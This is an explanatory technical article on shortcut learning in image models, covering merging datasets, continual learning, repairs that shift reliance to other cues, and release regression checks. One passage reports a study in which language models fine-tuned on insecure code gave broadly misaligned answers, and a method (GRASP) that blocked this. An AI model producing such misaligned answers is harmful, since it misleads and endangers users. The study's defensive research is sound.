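| 1,000 demonstrations of the same kind | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500, with distractors edited into the wrist view | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| 500, plus relabelled random and failed movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| 500, with both changes and more detailed instructions | 84% | 20% | 24% |

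Doubling the data hardly affected either shortcut, since a successful demonstration almost never shows a distractor close to the wrist or a gripper that has missed. Each targeted addition greatly reduced one kind of failure and left the other nearly unchanged. Each failure rate comes from 50 trials and is uncertain by about 13 points, so the drop from 68% to 66% could easily be chance, but the drop to 36% is much less likely to be.

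The recorded movement also had to remain correct for the edited image. When the researchers placed distractors anywhere in the wrist view, including in the gripper's path, success fell to 40%. The equivalent error for the road model would be painting a shadow so dark that it hides the obstacle while keeping the label "obstacle".

Whether a policy learns a spurious correlation depends on more than the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same simulated tasks, with a different viewpoint for each task. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 did the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never did the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials.

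Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the policy's visual features. Training then adjusts those features to make the classifier fail, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. This cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success on swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48%. With a newer policy, π0.5, one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The method also needs a task label for every example, and they tested it on only two tasks at a time, so changing the data is still the safer first step.

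### What to check before merging a batch

An engineer can do most of the checking by counting if each image has a record of where it came from. Large collections often lose that record. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched 565,000 medical scans from 1,034 public sets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. Duplicates give some scenes extra weight, and they can put the same image in both the training and test data. The researchers recommend storing each image's origin and known overlaps alongside the data, because a later search for duplicates will miss some.

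The next step is to calculate the obstacle rate for each source, and then for each lighting condition within each source. The two invented mergers show why both calculations are necessary.

| | Balanced images plus 40,000 new ones | Track plus city |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle rate in each source | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
| Obstacle rate with and without the cue, within each source | Old: 50% and 50%; new: 95% and 5% | Track: 90% and 90%; city: 10% and 10% |
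| Counterexamples in the merged set | 14% | 18% |

The share of counterexamples in the merged set reveals both the problem with the 40,000 new images and the problem with the track and city, but it can be calculated only for cues that someone has labelled. Comparing only the sources would miss the first problem, and comparing only the lighting within each source would miss the second.

That share also determines how much of a batch the engineer can use as is. The 40,000 new images contain 2,000 counterexamples. To keep the training set balanced, the engineer could add those and 2,000 of the ordinary images, and leave out the other 36,000. To use all 40,000, the engineer would have to give each counterexample in the merged set about six times the weight of an ordinary image, or collect 36,000 more counterexamples.

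The engineer can check for cues that nobody has labelled by training a classifier to predict which source an image came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes this as a widely used test for bias, including in image sets for self-driving vehicles. The test works best when run separately on obstacle images and clear-road images, so that the classifier can't predict the source from whether an obstacle is present.

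Image sources are often easy to tell apart. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of the four X-ray collections that Compton and colleagues had used. They converted the images to the same file format and size and covered the corners, where hospitals often put markers. A standard network still identified the source with about 99% accuracy, even when it saw only the heart and lungs. A successful source classifier means that a model could use the source as a cue and that the engineer should equalise the label rates across sources before merging, but it is no reason to reject a batch.

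A simpler classifier can help to choose between batches. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used logistic regression to score how distinguishable the intensive-care records of each pair of hospitals were, across 12 hospitals. A model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at the other when the score was higher, but the correlation was only −0.30. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. However, adding the three most similar hospitals reduced accuracy on the worst group of patients from 75% to 50%. Those groups were small, so the drop may be partly due to chance, but a batch that scores as similar still needs a trial training run with accuracy measured by group.

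## How fine-tuning and repairs can restore or strengthen shortcuts

Teams often update a model by fine-tuning the current version on the latest batch of images, because that takes less compute than retraining on all the data. The new version starts from the old version's weights, including any that support a shortcut. Whether the shortcut survives depends on the new images and on how strongly the training method limits changes to the model's existing behavior.

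### Forgetting

Fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the new images. If the old images aren't part of that average, the weights can drift away from the values that those images need. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy forgetting, and measure it as

forgetting = best earlier accuracy on the old images − current accuracy on them.

If a road model is 95% accurate on daytime images and fine-tuning on night images lowers that accuracy to 83%, the forgetting is 12 percentage points.

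Continual learning is the study of models that train on one batch after another. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier batches. Learning without forgetting uses distillation to keep the new model's outputs close to the old model's. Experience replay stores some old images and mixes them into the new training data. Each method has a setting, such as the penalty strength or the number of stored images, that balances keeping old knowledge (stability) against learning from new images (plasticity).

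None of these methods distinguishes useful knowledge from a shortcut. Suppose the old road model has a shadow weight of 3, and fine-tuning adds a penalty of λ × (change in weight)². Lowering the shadow weight to 0 incurs a penalty of 9λ, even if shadows are uninformative in the new images. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, points out that a penalty based on each weight's importance protects the weights behind a spurious cue because the old model relied on them. Removing the shortcut may require a temporary rise in the loss on old images, which these methods try to prevent.

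Lesort also describes locally spurious cues, which predict the label within one batch but not across all batches. If one batch contains only red cars and white bikes, colour separates the two perfectly until a later batch includes a white car. Replay, which mixes old images with new ones, can help because it brings the proportions closer to those of the whole collection.

### Old bias on new images, new bias on old ones

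In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether a bias could pass between batches in either direction. In forward transfer, a model learns a bias from one batch and applies it to a later batch whose training images are unbiased. In backward transfer, a biased new batch makes the model biased on old images that it had previously classified without that bias.

Three experiments each used a different cue. The first divided small photographs into batches of ten classes and turned some of them grey. In a biased batch, up to 99% of the training images in half the classes were in colour, and up to 99% in the other half were grey. The second used celebrity faces, with "young" as the label and gender as the cue, and put smiling and unsmiling faces in separate batches. The third used a watermark as the cue, and trained on ImageNet classes with or without "carton", the class whose training images often carry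 the watermark.

The researchers measured bias for colour and watermarks with the bias-flipped misclassification rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong when only the cue changes. For faces, they compared accuracy between groups because they couldn't change a person's gender in a photograph.

| Cue | Old bias on new images | New bias on old images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or grey | Present even after plain fine-tuning | Present, and strongest after plain fine-tuning |
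| Gender | Absent after plain fine-tuning, but present with methods that limit forgetting | Present, and strongest after plain fine-tuning |
| Watermark | Present even after plain fine-tuning | No difference in the overall rate |

Methods that favored stability (protecting old knowledge) over plasticity (learning freely) carried more of the old bias over to new images, but a biased new batch changed their results on old images less. Freezing the model's weights prevents this backward transfer altogether, but it also stops the model from learning much that is new.

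In the watermark test, the model learned a new shortcut that the overall error figures did not reveal. In one comparison, adding a watermark to old images made 29.36% of correct answers wrong when the new batch had included cartons and 29.44% when it hadn't. But with cartons in the batch, 5.69% of the answers changed to "carton". Without them, more answers changed to other new classes, because a model that has just learned new classes tends to overuse them. The researchers found the shortcut only by checking which wrong answers the model gave.

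Bias could also persist through many batches of data. In a sequence of ten, a colour bias from the first batch was still measurable on the tenth, although the other nine were unbiased. In a sequence of five, the bias on the last batch grew with the number of biased batches before it. When one batch of faces linked "young" to gender and the next linked "young" to smiling, the model showed both biases on a third batch that had neither.

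In the colour sequences, models with more and less bias had roughly the same accuracy. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues more generally that average accuracy, and the usual scores for how one batch affects another, can't show whether a model relies on a robust feature or a spurious cue. An engineer who tracks only forgetting could therefore prefer an update that preserves a shortcut.

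Shortcuts can also cause forgetting. *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses legs to tell dogs from birds. If earlier batches contained other animals with legs, the model may now call them dogs. During training, the researchers blocked the parts of each image that activated the network most, on the theory that these parts often contain shortcuts. With two methods built on pretrained networks, this reduced forgetting by an average of 47% of its original level. With five other methods, the average reduction was only 6.5%, and forgetting increased in two of the 25 comparisons.

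Blocking the most active parts worked better than blocking random ones, so the benefit didn't come only from hiding part of an image during training. But the most active parts may include the object itself, and the method has to keep adjusting how much it blocks.

### Retraining the last layer on stored images

Lee and colleagues proposed a simple remedy that combines continual learning with last-layer retraining. While the model trains on successive batches, the engineer stores a small sample with the same number of images from each group. A store of 2,000 road images, for example, would hold 500 from each of the four groups. When the store is full, a new image from a smaller group replaces one from the largest group. After the last batch, the engineer retrains the final layer on the stored images.

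These are the results for ten batches of colour and grey photographs, with 2,000 stored images:

| Training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flipped rate before | Flipped rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.5% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 30.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 35.6% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 59.6% | 66.9% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
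| Experience replay | 60.8% | 65.0% | 25.5% | 17.6% |

Part of plain fine-tuning's large gain comes simply from having any old images. Replay gives the fairest comparison because it already used 2,000 stored images before the repair. Retraining on a balanced sample still lowered replay's flipped rate by about 8 points.

The benefit was smaller on eight batches of faces. With replay and 640 stored images, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 37.5 to 30.5 points, and overall accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0%. The gap varied by several points between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

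The engineer has to store a balanced sample. A random sample of the original road images would have nine ordinary images for every counterexample, and replaying it would keep teaching the model the shadow rule. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, a later study of the same problem, found that biases in the training data affect the stored images as well as the incoming ones, and that the resulting shortcuts make forgetting worse.

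Retraining the final layer also needs group labels, and it leaves the features biased. Lee and colleagues compared the network's features for colour and grey versions of the same images, and found that the two sets of features grew less alike as the bias became stronger. Retraining the final layer doesn't reverse that change, so another round of fine-tuning could bring the bias back.

### When new data remove an inherited bias

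The face experiment shows that a model can lose an inherited bias during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied when this happens. They trained one network to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as glasses. They measured bias as the difference between the false positive rates for women and men. The false positive rate is the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

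Starting from the gender network caused more bias than starting from the other networks for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. Models were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new images and when it was harder to recognise than gender.

With enough new images, the choice of starting network stopped affecting bias. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to recognise and had a stronger link to gender.

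A modest change to the fine-tuning images could remove much of the bias. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a network on images in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The network's false positive rate was 46 points higher for men than for women. They then changed the proportion of women but kept the test images the same.

| Share of women among fine-tuning images with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
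|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

These changes required more images of the rarer combinations. Reweighting existing images also helped, but less. At a weighted share of 40%, the gap was 17 points and the AUC was 0.86.

For the road model, a few thousand balanced images may be enough to overwrite an inherited shadow rule if obstacles are easy to recognise. Small or distant obstacles would probably require more images. When the researchers used only 128 fine-tuning images, they had to change the proportions more.

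They used one network design and trained all its layers. Earlier research they cite found that bias could persist even when the new data didn't contain it, and they think the frozen layers in that research explain the difference. A team that freezes most of its network to save time should therefore expect less overwriting. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that penalties that hold the old weights in place could also reduce overwriting.

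### A repair that strengthens another cue

A repair can also cause a regression. In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a model on an unbiased batch of images and then on a biased one, and used Group DRO to remove the new bias. This reduced the bias on the second batch but also lowered accuracy on the first. The repair had adjusted the weights for the second batch without preserving accuracy on the first.

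A model may also replace one shortcut with another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars data set to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The task is to tell urban cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car in the centre, an urban or rural background, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The two cues are independent within each type of car, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

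With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on images with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training data. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were. The first two drops measure reliance on each cue separately, which worst-group accuracy doesn't do.

The researchers then applied repairs designed for a single shortcut. In the table, a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

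| Method | Cue labels used in training | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO | Both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Discarding images to balance groups | Background only | −1.3 | 36.4 |
| Discarding images to balance groups | Object only | 60.2 | −2.5 |
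| Last-layer retraining | Background only | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object only | 19.1 | 8.6 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| CutMix (pasting part of one image into another) | None | 45.0 | 4.8 |

Every repair that used labels for one cue increased reliance on the other. Group DRO with background labels more than doubled the accuracy drop for unusual objects. The repair would still have looked successful in a test of the background alone, and accuracy on data with the training proportions was 96.0%.

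Discarding images caused the largest increases, perhaps because it removes so many counterexamples. Balancing the backgrounds means keeping the 5% of images with an unusual background and an equal number of the others. The object still matches the car in 95% of the remaining images, but only a tenth of the counterexamples, the images with an unusual object, are left. Last-layer retraining caused much smaller increases, but it also reduced reliance on the labelled cue less.

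The results for Just Train Twice depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The first model's errors were therefore mainly on images with unusual backgrounds after one pass, and a larger share were on images with unusual objects after two. The second model learned to avoid whichever cue those errors had exposed and relied more on the other.

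Removing a model's reliance on one cue can strengthen its reliance on another. Suppose the road images have two cues, a shadow and a bright scene, and each matches the label in 90% of images, independently of the other. Code each cue as +1 or −1 and give it a weight of 1, in a model that hasn't yet learned to use the obstacle. With the logistic loss, the average gradient pushing the brightness weight up is about 0.09. If a repair sets the shadow weight to zero, the model becomes less confident on images where both cues match the label, so those images push harder on the remaining weights. The average gradient on the brightness weight rises to about 0.17. The gradient on the obstacle weight also rises, from about 0.20 to 0.32, but in a real network the obstacle is harder to detect than brightness, so the model may learn to rely more on brightness first.

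### The carton watermark

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where nobody had planted the cues. The watermark on carton images in the training set consists of Chinese characters across the centre, and none of the cartons in the validation set have it. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, including some trained on billions of images, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

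They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with altered images, each time targeting one cue.

| Training images | Overall drop with watermark | Rise for cartons with watermark | Drop with altered texture | Drop with mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added at random | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures altered | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
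| Backgrounds altered | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

The side effects here are much weaker than in UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference between a 30-point rise and a 36-point rise is three images. The overall drop with a watermark barely changed when the researchers altered textures or backgrounds. A plausible reason for the texture result is that the program that altered textures left the watermark visible and sometimes made it stand out more.

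Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of image alteration. Another small classifier estimates which kind a new image resembles, and the model combines the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy dropped by 2.1 points with an unusual background, 2.7 with an unusual object and 5.9 with both. The method doesn't need cue labels, but the engineer has to know every cue and have a way to alter it.

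### Why camera traces behaved differently

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) report a result that they say contradicts the Whac-A-Mole finding. They added a linear layer to trained networks to transform the features. They then alternated between training a classifier to identify an image's JPEG compression from the transformed features and training the new layer to prevent this while keeping the features close to the originals.

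The training targeted only compression, but it also reduced the influence of other traces. For a ResNet-50, changing the compression of the comparison images altered recognition accuracy by 2.7 points before the training and 0.8 points after it. The effect of resizing fell from 4.2 to 2.3 points, and that of camera type from 3.5 to 2.3. Ordinary recognition accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.2%.

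One likely explanation is that the traces share features. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave fine patterns in the pixels, and networks trained to rely on compression had also become more sensitive to resizing. Weakening a shared feature would weaken several shortcuts at once. This would be less likely with a cow and a country road, which have much less in common.

The repairs also differ in what their training losses reward. Most of the methods that Li and colleagues tested train the model to predict the type of car, so using a cue that still predicts it 95% of the time reduces the loss. The added layer in the 2026 experiments trains without class labels, so its loss doesn't reward the network for finding a substitute cue. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because altering colours and blurring images during ordinary labelled training also reduced several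 traces together. Those alterations disturb many pixel patterns directly.

The strength of the cues may matter as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the natural association between compression and class in ImageNet is 0.047, compared with 0.9 for a two-way cue that matches the label 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars. These values aren't strictly comparable when the number of categories differs, but a model has little to gain from switching to a weak cue.

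Nobody has tested these explanations against each other by applying the same repair to related and unrelated cues of equal strength. Stojnić and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks came to rely more on visible cues, such as backgrounds. For the road model, a repair aimed at overall brightness might also reduce reliance on colour casts, since both affect the whole image. It seems less likely to reduce reliance on cast shadows or test-track scenery.

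### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

Most of these repairs need to know the cue. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that tries to infer it from the way fine-tuning changes the weights. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, and record the change in each of the adjusted weight matrices.
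2. Use singular value decomposition to find the strongest single direction in each change. Two vectors, u and v, describe this direction.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, return to the original and fine-tune again. At each step, remove the part of the gradient that lies along the recorded direction.

If G is the gradient for one matrix, the last stage replaces it with

G − (uᵀGv) × uvᵀ.

Suppose the first round changed only two entries of a 2×2 matrix, the top left by 3 and the bottom right by 1. The strongest direction of change is the top left entry. If the gradient in the second round has rows (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), GRASP changes the first row to (0, 0.1) and leaves the second row unchanged. In a real network, the strongest direction usually involves many entries.

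The method assumes that the spurious signal pushes the weights in a consistent direction, that the real task spreads its changes over many directions, and that the spurious signal is much stronger than the task signal. Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that the match between the recorded direction and the true spurious one is at least

1 − 2T / (S√r) − sampling error,

where S is the strength of the spurious signal, T is the strength of the task signal and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. A perfect match is 1. If S is five times T and r is 25, the bound is 0.92 before sampling error. If the task uses only one direction, it falls to 0.6.

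The researchers tested GRASP only on language models. In one test, they trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on examples of insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. After normal fine-tuning, 59.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned by one standard measure. With GRASP, 0% were, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. On a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. On the same chat model, it more than halved a political drift caused by training on financial posts from Reddit.

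The coding test also produced something like the Whac-A-Mole effect. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the direction to block, 1.0% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 9.8% after two. They attribute the increase to the model learning the same behaviour through new directions. With the directions GRASP selected, the rate was still 0% after three passes.

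In these tests, unlike in the road problem, every example contained the unwanted signal, because all the insecure code shared the same malicious style. Only half of the road images contain a shadow, and some of those are counterexamples. If the obstacle produces the strongest change in the weights, GRASP could block that useful signal instead of the shadow, so an engineer would have to check what the recorded directions respond to.

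Even if GRASP worked on images, it would only stop fine-tuning from adding reliance on the cue. A road model that already had a shadow weight of 3 would keep that weight. The method would suit a repaired model that the engineer wants to update with a batch that may contain a new shortcut.

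## Checking a retrained model before release

Any update can bring back a shortcut that an engineer has already fixed, and overall accuracy may not reveal it. Suppose the current road model gets 90% of 50,000 test images right and a retrained candidate gets 91%. On 1,000 of those images, which show clear roads with shadows, accuracy falls from 94% to 78%. The candidate makes 160 more errors in this group, but that is only 0.32% of all test images. It gets 660 more of the other 49,000 images right, so the total number of correct answers still rises by 500.

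A release check that would catch this has five steps:

1. Before training, write down the measurements that will decide the release, with a limit for each.
2. Train the candidate several times with different random seeds, and choose one version using validation images.
3. Compare that version with the current one image by image, on a general test set and on a permanent test set for each error that the team has fixed.
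4. Keep the current version if the candidate breaks a limit.
5. After release, measure accuracy for the same groups on new images.

### A permanent test set for every fixed error

Software engineers who fix a bug often add a test that reproduces it, then run that test on every later version. The equivalent for the shadow bug is a set of counterexample images, kept out of training, that show clear roads with shadows and obstacles without shadows. The set needs both kinds because a model that always answered "clear" would get every clear road right.

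Tesla described a similar routine in a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, according to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Tesla ran models in "ghost mode", in which they made predictions without controlling the car. Engineers turned wrong predictions into new tests, added similar examples to the training set and retrained the model. One release went through this loop seven times, and its final data set had six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second videos.

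In that routine, the failed image becomes a test and only similar images go into training, so the model can't pass by memorising it.

It also helps to record which images each repair corrected. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* separately tracks the answers that became correct in the previous training stage. Suppose the shadow repair corrected 300 of the 1,000 images of clear roads with shadows, and a later version gets 60 of those 300 wrong again. If nothing else changes, accuracy on the group falls by only 6 points, even though the model has lost a fifth of the corrections.

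### Comparing two versions image by image

The difference in accuracy between the old and retrained models doesn't show how many answers changed, so the engineer needs each model's answer for every image as well as its overall accuracy.

Suppose the engineer rejects the first candidate, adds counterexample images to the training set and trains a second one. On the 1,000 clear roads with shadows, it has 30 negative flips and 14 positive flips, so accuracy falls from 94.0% to 92.4%. The other 956 images don't help to separate the versions, because both models are right or both are wrong. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the two counts would typically differ by about √44 ≈ 6.6. They actually differ by 16:

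(30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) ≈ 2.4 standard errors.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. If the two accuracies were treated as coming from different sets of images, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, because that calculation ignores how often the models agree.

A team that checks many groups will see some gaps by chance. If there is no real change in any of 20 independent groups, the probability of at least one gap this large is about 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. A borderline result is a good reason to collect more images of that group and test again.

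The paired test compares two particular models, so it can't show whether the new training data or an unlucky seed caused the drop. Repeating the training with different seeds can show this. If five runs score 93%, 94%, 78%, 95% and 93% on the shadow group, the training procedure sometimes produces a model that relies on shadows. The engineer could release one of the good models, but the next retraining might produce another bad one. If all five score about 78%, the data or the method needs to change.

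The engineer should use validation images to choose between training runs, then test only the chosen version. If the test images also influence the choice, that version's test score will be too high.

### How many images are enough

Suppose a retrained model makes no errors on 300 images of clear roads with shadows. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of a perfect score, so the result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% is still possible, and at that rate a car that passed 200 shadows an hour would see about two imaginary obstacles an hour. In general, zero failures in n images gives an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a failure.

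This calculation assumes that the images are independent. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, but they may all show the same shadow.

Larger test sets are necessary when a team uses them repeatedly. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labelled images a team needs to test H models with a measurement error of at most ε and a probability δ that any result is wrong. For the accuracy of the new model alone, it is

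n = (ln H − ln δ) / (2ε²).

This assumes that the developers don't see the results. If they learn whether each model passed, they can adjust the next one to suit the test, and H becomes 2ᴴ to allow for every possible sequence of passes and failures. These are the figures for 32 models and δ = 0.0001:

| Largest error | Accuracy of new model, results withheld | Accuracy of new model, results shared | Difference between old and new, results withheld | Difference between old and new, results shared |
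|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

These numbers are high partly because the formulas allow for the worst case. They drop sharply when two versions of the model usually agree. The engineer can run both on unlabelled images and label only those where their predictions differ, since the rest can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of images, about 2,200 labels per new model are enough to measure the difference to within 1 percentage point.

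Labelling only the images on which the two versions disagree misses the errors they share. If both mistake the same shadow for an obstacle, nobody labels the image and the error goes undetected. The permanent test sets therefore still need a label for every image.

### Rate and impact

The negative flip rate can't be higher than the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare groups or updates with very different error rates. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore introduced negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips:

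impact = negative flip rate / new model's error rate.

Suppose the first road candidate had 170 negative flips and 10 positive flips on the 1,000 clear roads with shadows. Its negative flip rate there is 17%. It makes 220 errors in the group, 170 of which the old model avoided, so the impact is 170 / 220 = 77%.

Cai and colleagues trained a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, then retrained it with only the random seed changed. The negative flip rate was 1.55% for individual words and 3.67% for whole sentences. But the program made far fewer errors on words, so retraining accounted for a larger share of its word errors (an impact of 18.8%) than of its sentence errors (10.2%).

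Impact is less suitable as a release limit because it can rise when a model improves. If two candidates each have 100 negative flips, but one makes 1,000 errors in total and the other 500, their impacts are 10% and 20%. The second candidate is better, because it makes half as many errors and breaks no more images than the first. A limit on the raw negative flip rate treats the two equally, and a separate limit on accuracy can favor the second.

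Yan and colleagues use another adjustment, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This ratio was 30.5% for the two ResNet-18 runs described earlier, and focal distillation reduced it to 11.1%. Because the ratio corrects for both models' error rates, it is better suited to comparing methods than to deciding on a single release.

Teams should also check which images a reported rate covers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, instead of by all items. For the shadow group, this gives 170 / 940 = 18.1% instead of 17%. If the old model had been right only half the time, the result would be double the rate over all images. The paper also found no signal that reliably predicts which of a language model's answers will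 flip. At least for those models, a team can't replace the item-by-item comparison with a simple check such as the model's confidence.

### Setting limits in advance

A limit is only useful if the team can't change it after seeing the result. Renggli and colleagues built a system in which users write release conditions in terms of the new accuracy, the old accuracy and the share of changed answers. For example, a condition might require the new model to be at least 2 points more accurate, or to change fewer than 10% of the old model's answers. The system compares each condition with a confidence interval, so the result can be true, false or unknown. The user also decides in advance whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a failure, and it should count as a failure when the condition checks that a safety error is still fixed.

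If a release check blocks only statistically significant drops in accuracy, a smaller test set makes it easier to pass. With 3 negative flips and 1 positive flip in 100 images, accuracy falls by 2 points, but that is only one standard error, too little to be significant. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any drop is smaller than a chosen margin. The second road candidate's drop of 1.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.9 points, so it fails a test with a 1-point margin because the interval extends past 1 point. With flips this common, even a candidate whose positive and negative flips cancelled exactly would need about 1,700 test images to pass.

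Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, apply this idea to several measurements at once. An update is acceptable if no measurement falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. They also studied the effect of repeating the test over many updates. Suppose the first repaired road model was 95% accurate on the shadow group, and each update loses 0.8 points. Every update is within a 1-point margin when compared with the previous version, but after ten updates accuracy is down to 87%. Drug regulators call this decline "bio-creep".

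Comparing each candidate with the first repaired version would stop the decline at the second update. But if that were the only comparison, a model that had improved to 98% could fall back to 94.5% and still pass. The engineer should compare the candidate with both the first repaired version and the version it would replace.

| Measurement | Limit, set before training | Second candidate | Outcome |
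|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No lower than the current version | Rises from 90% to 91% | Pass |
| Overall negative flip rate | At most 3.5% | 2.8% | Pass |
| Shadow group, compared with the current version | 95% interval excludes a drop of more than 1 point | Drop of 0.3 to 2.9 points | Fail |
| Shadow group, compared with the first repaired version | 95% interval excludes a drop of more than 1 point | Drop of 1.2 to 4.0 points | Fail |

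Bad updates can also pass by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, performance regularly eroded under simple policies that used the same significance level every time. Policies that limited bad approvals over the whole series controlled the erosion and still approved most of the useful updates they could have. Their guarantees assume that the data stay the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this assumption often fails in practice.

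When a candidate fails, the flipped images can help decide what to collect next. In an idealised experiment, Benkert and colleagues chose new training images only from those that had just become negative flips. This method was among the most accurate they tried, and the negative flip rate fell over successive rounds. For the road model, this would mean looking for new scenes that resemble the flipped test images, without adding the test images themselves to the training set.

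### Rules for medical devices and driverless cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published guidance on such updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under this guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The FDA first issued the guidance in December 2024 and the final version in August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

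In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends keeping test data away from developers and setting acceptance criteria in advance. It also recommends comparing each modified device with the original and the last modified version. If a change fails testing and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not make the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

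In one example in the guidance, a manufacturer retrains software that warns of a patient's deterioration, aiming to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer of them while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The road model needs to meet the same two conditions, because the easiest way to stop it reacting to shadows is to make it less likely to report any obstacle. The recommendations aren't binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally illegal.

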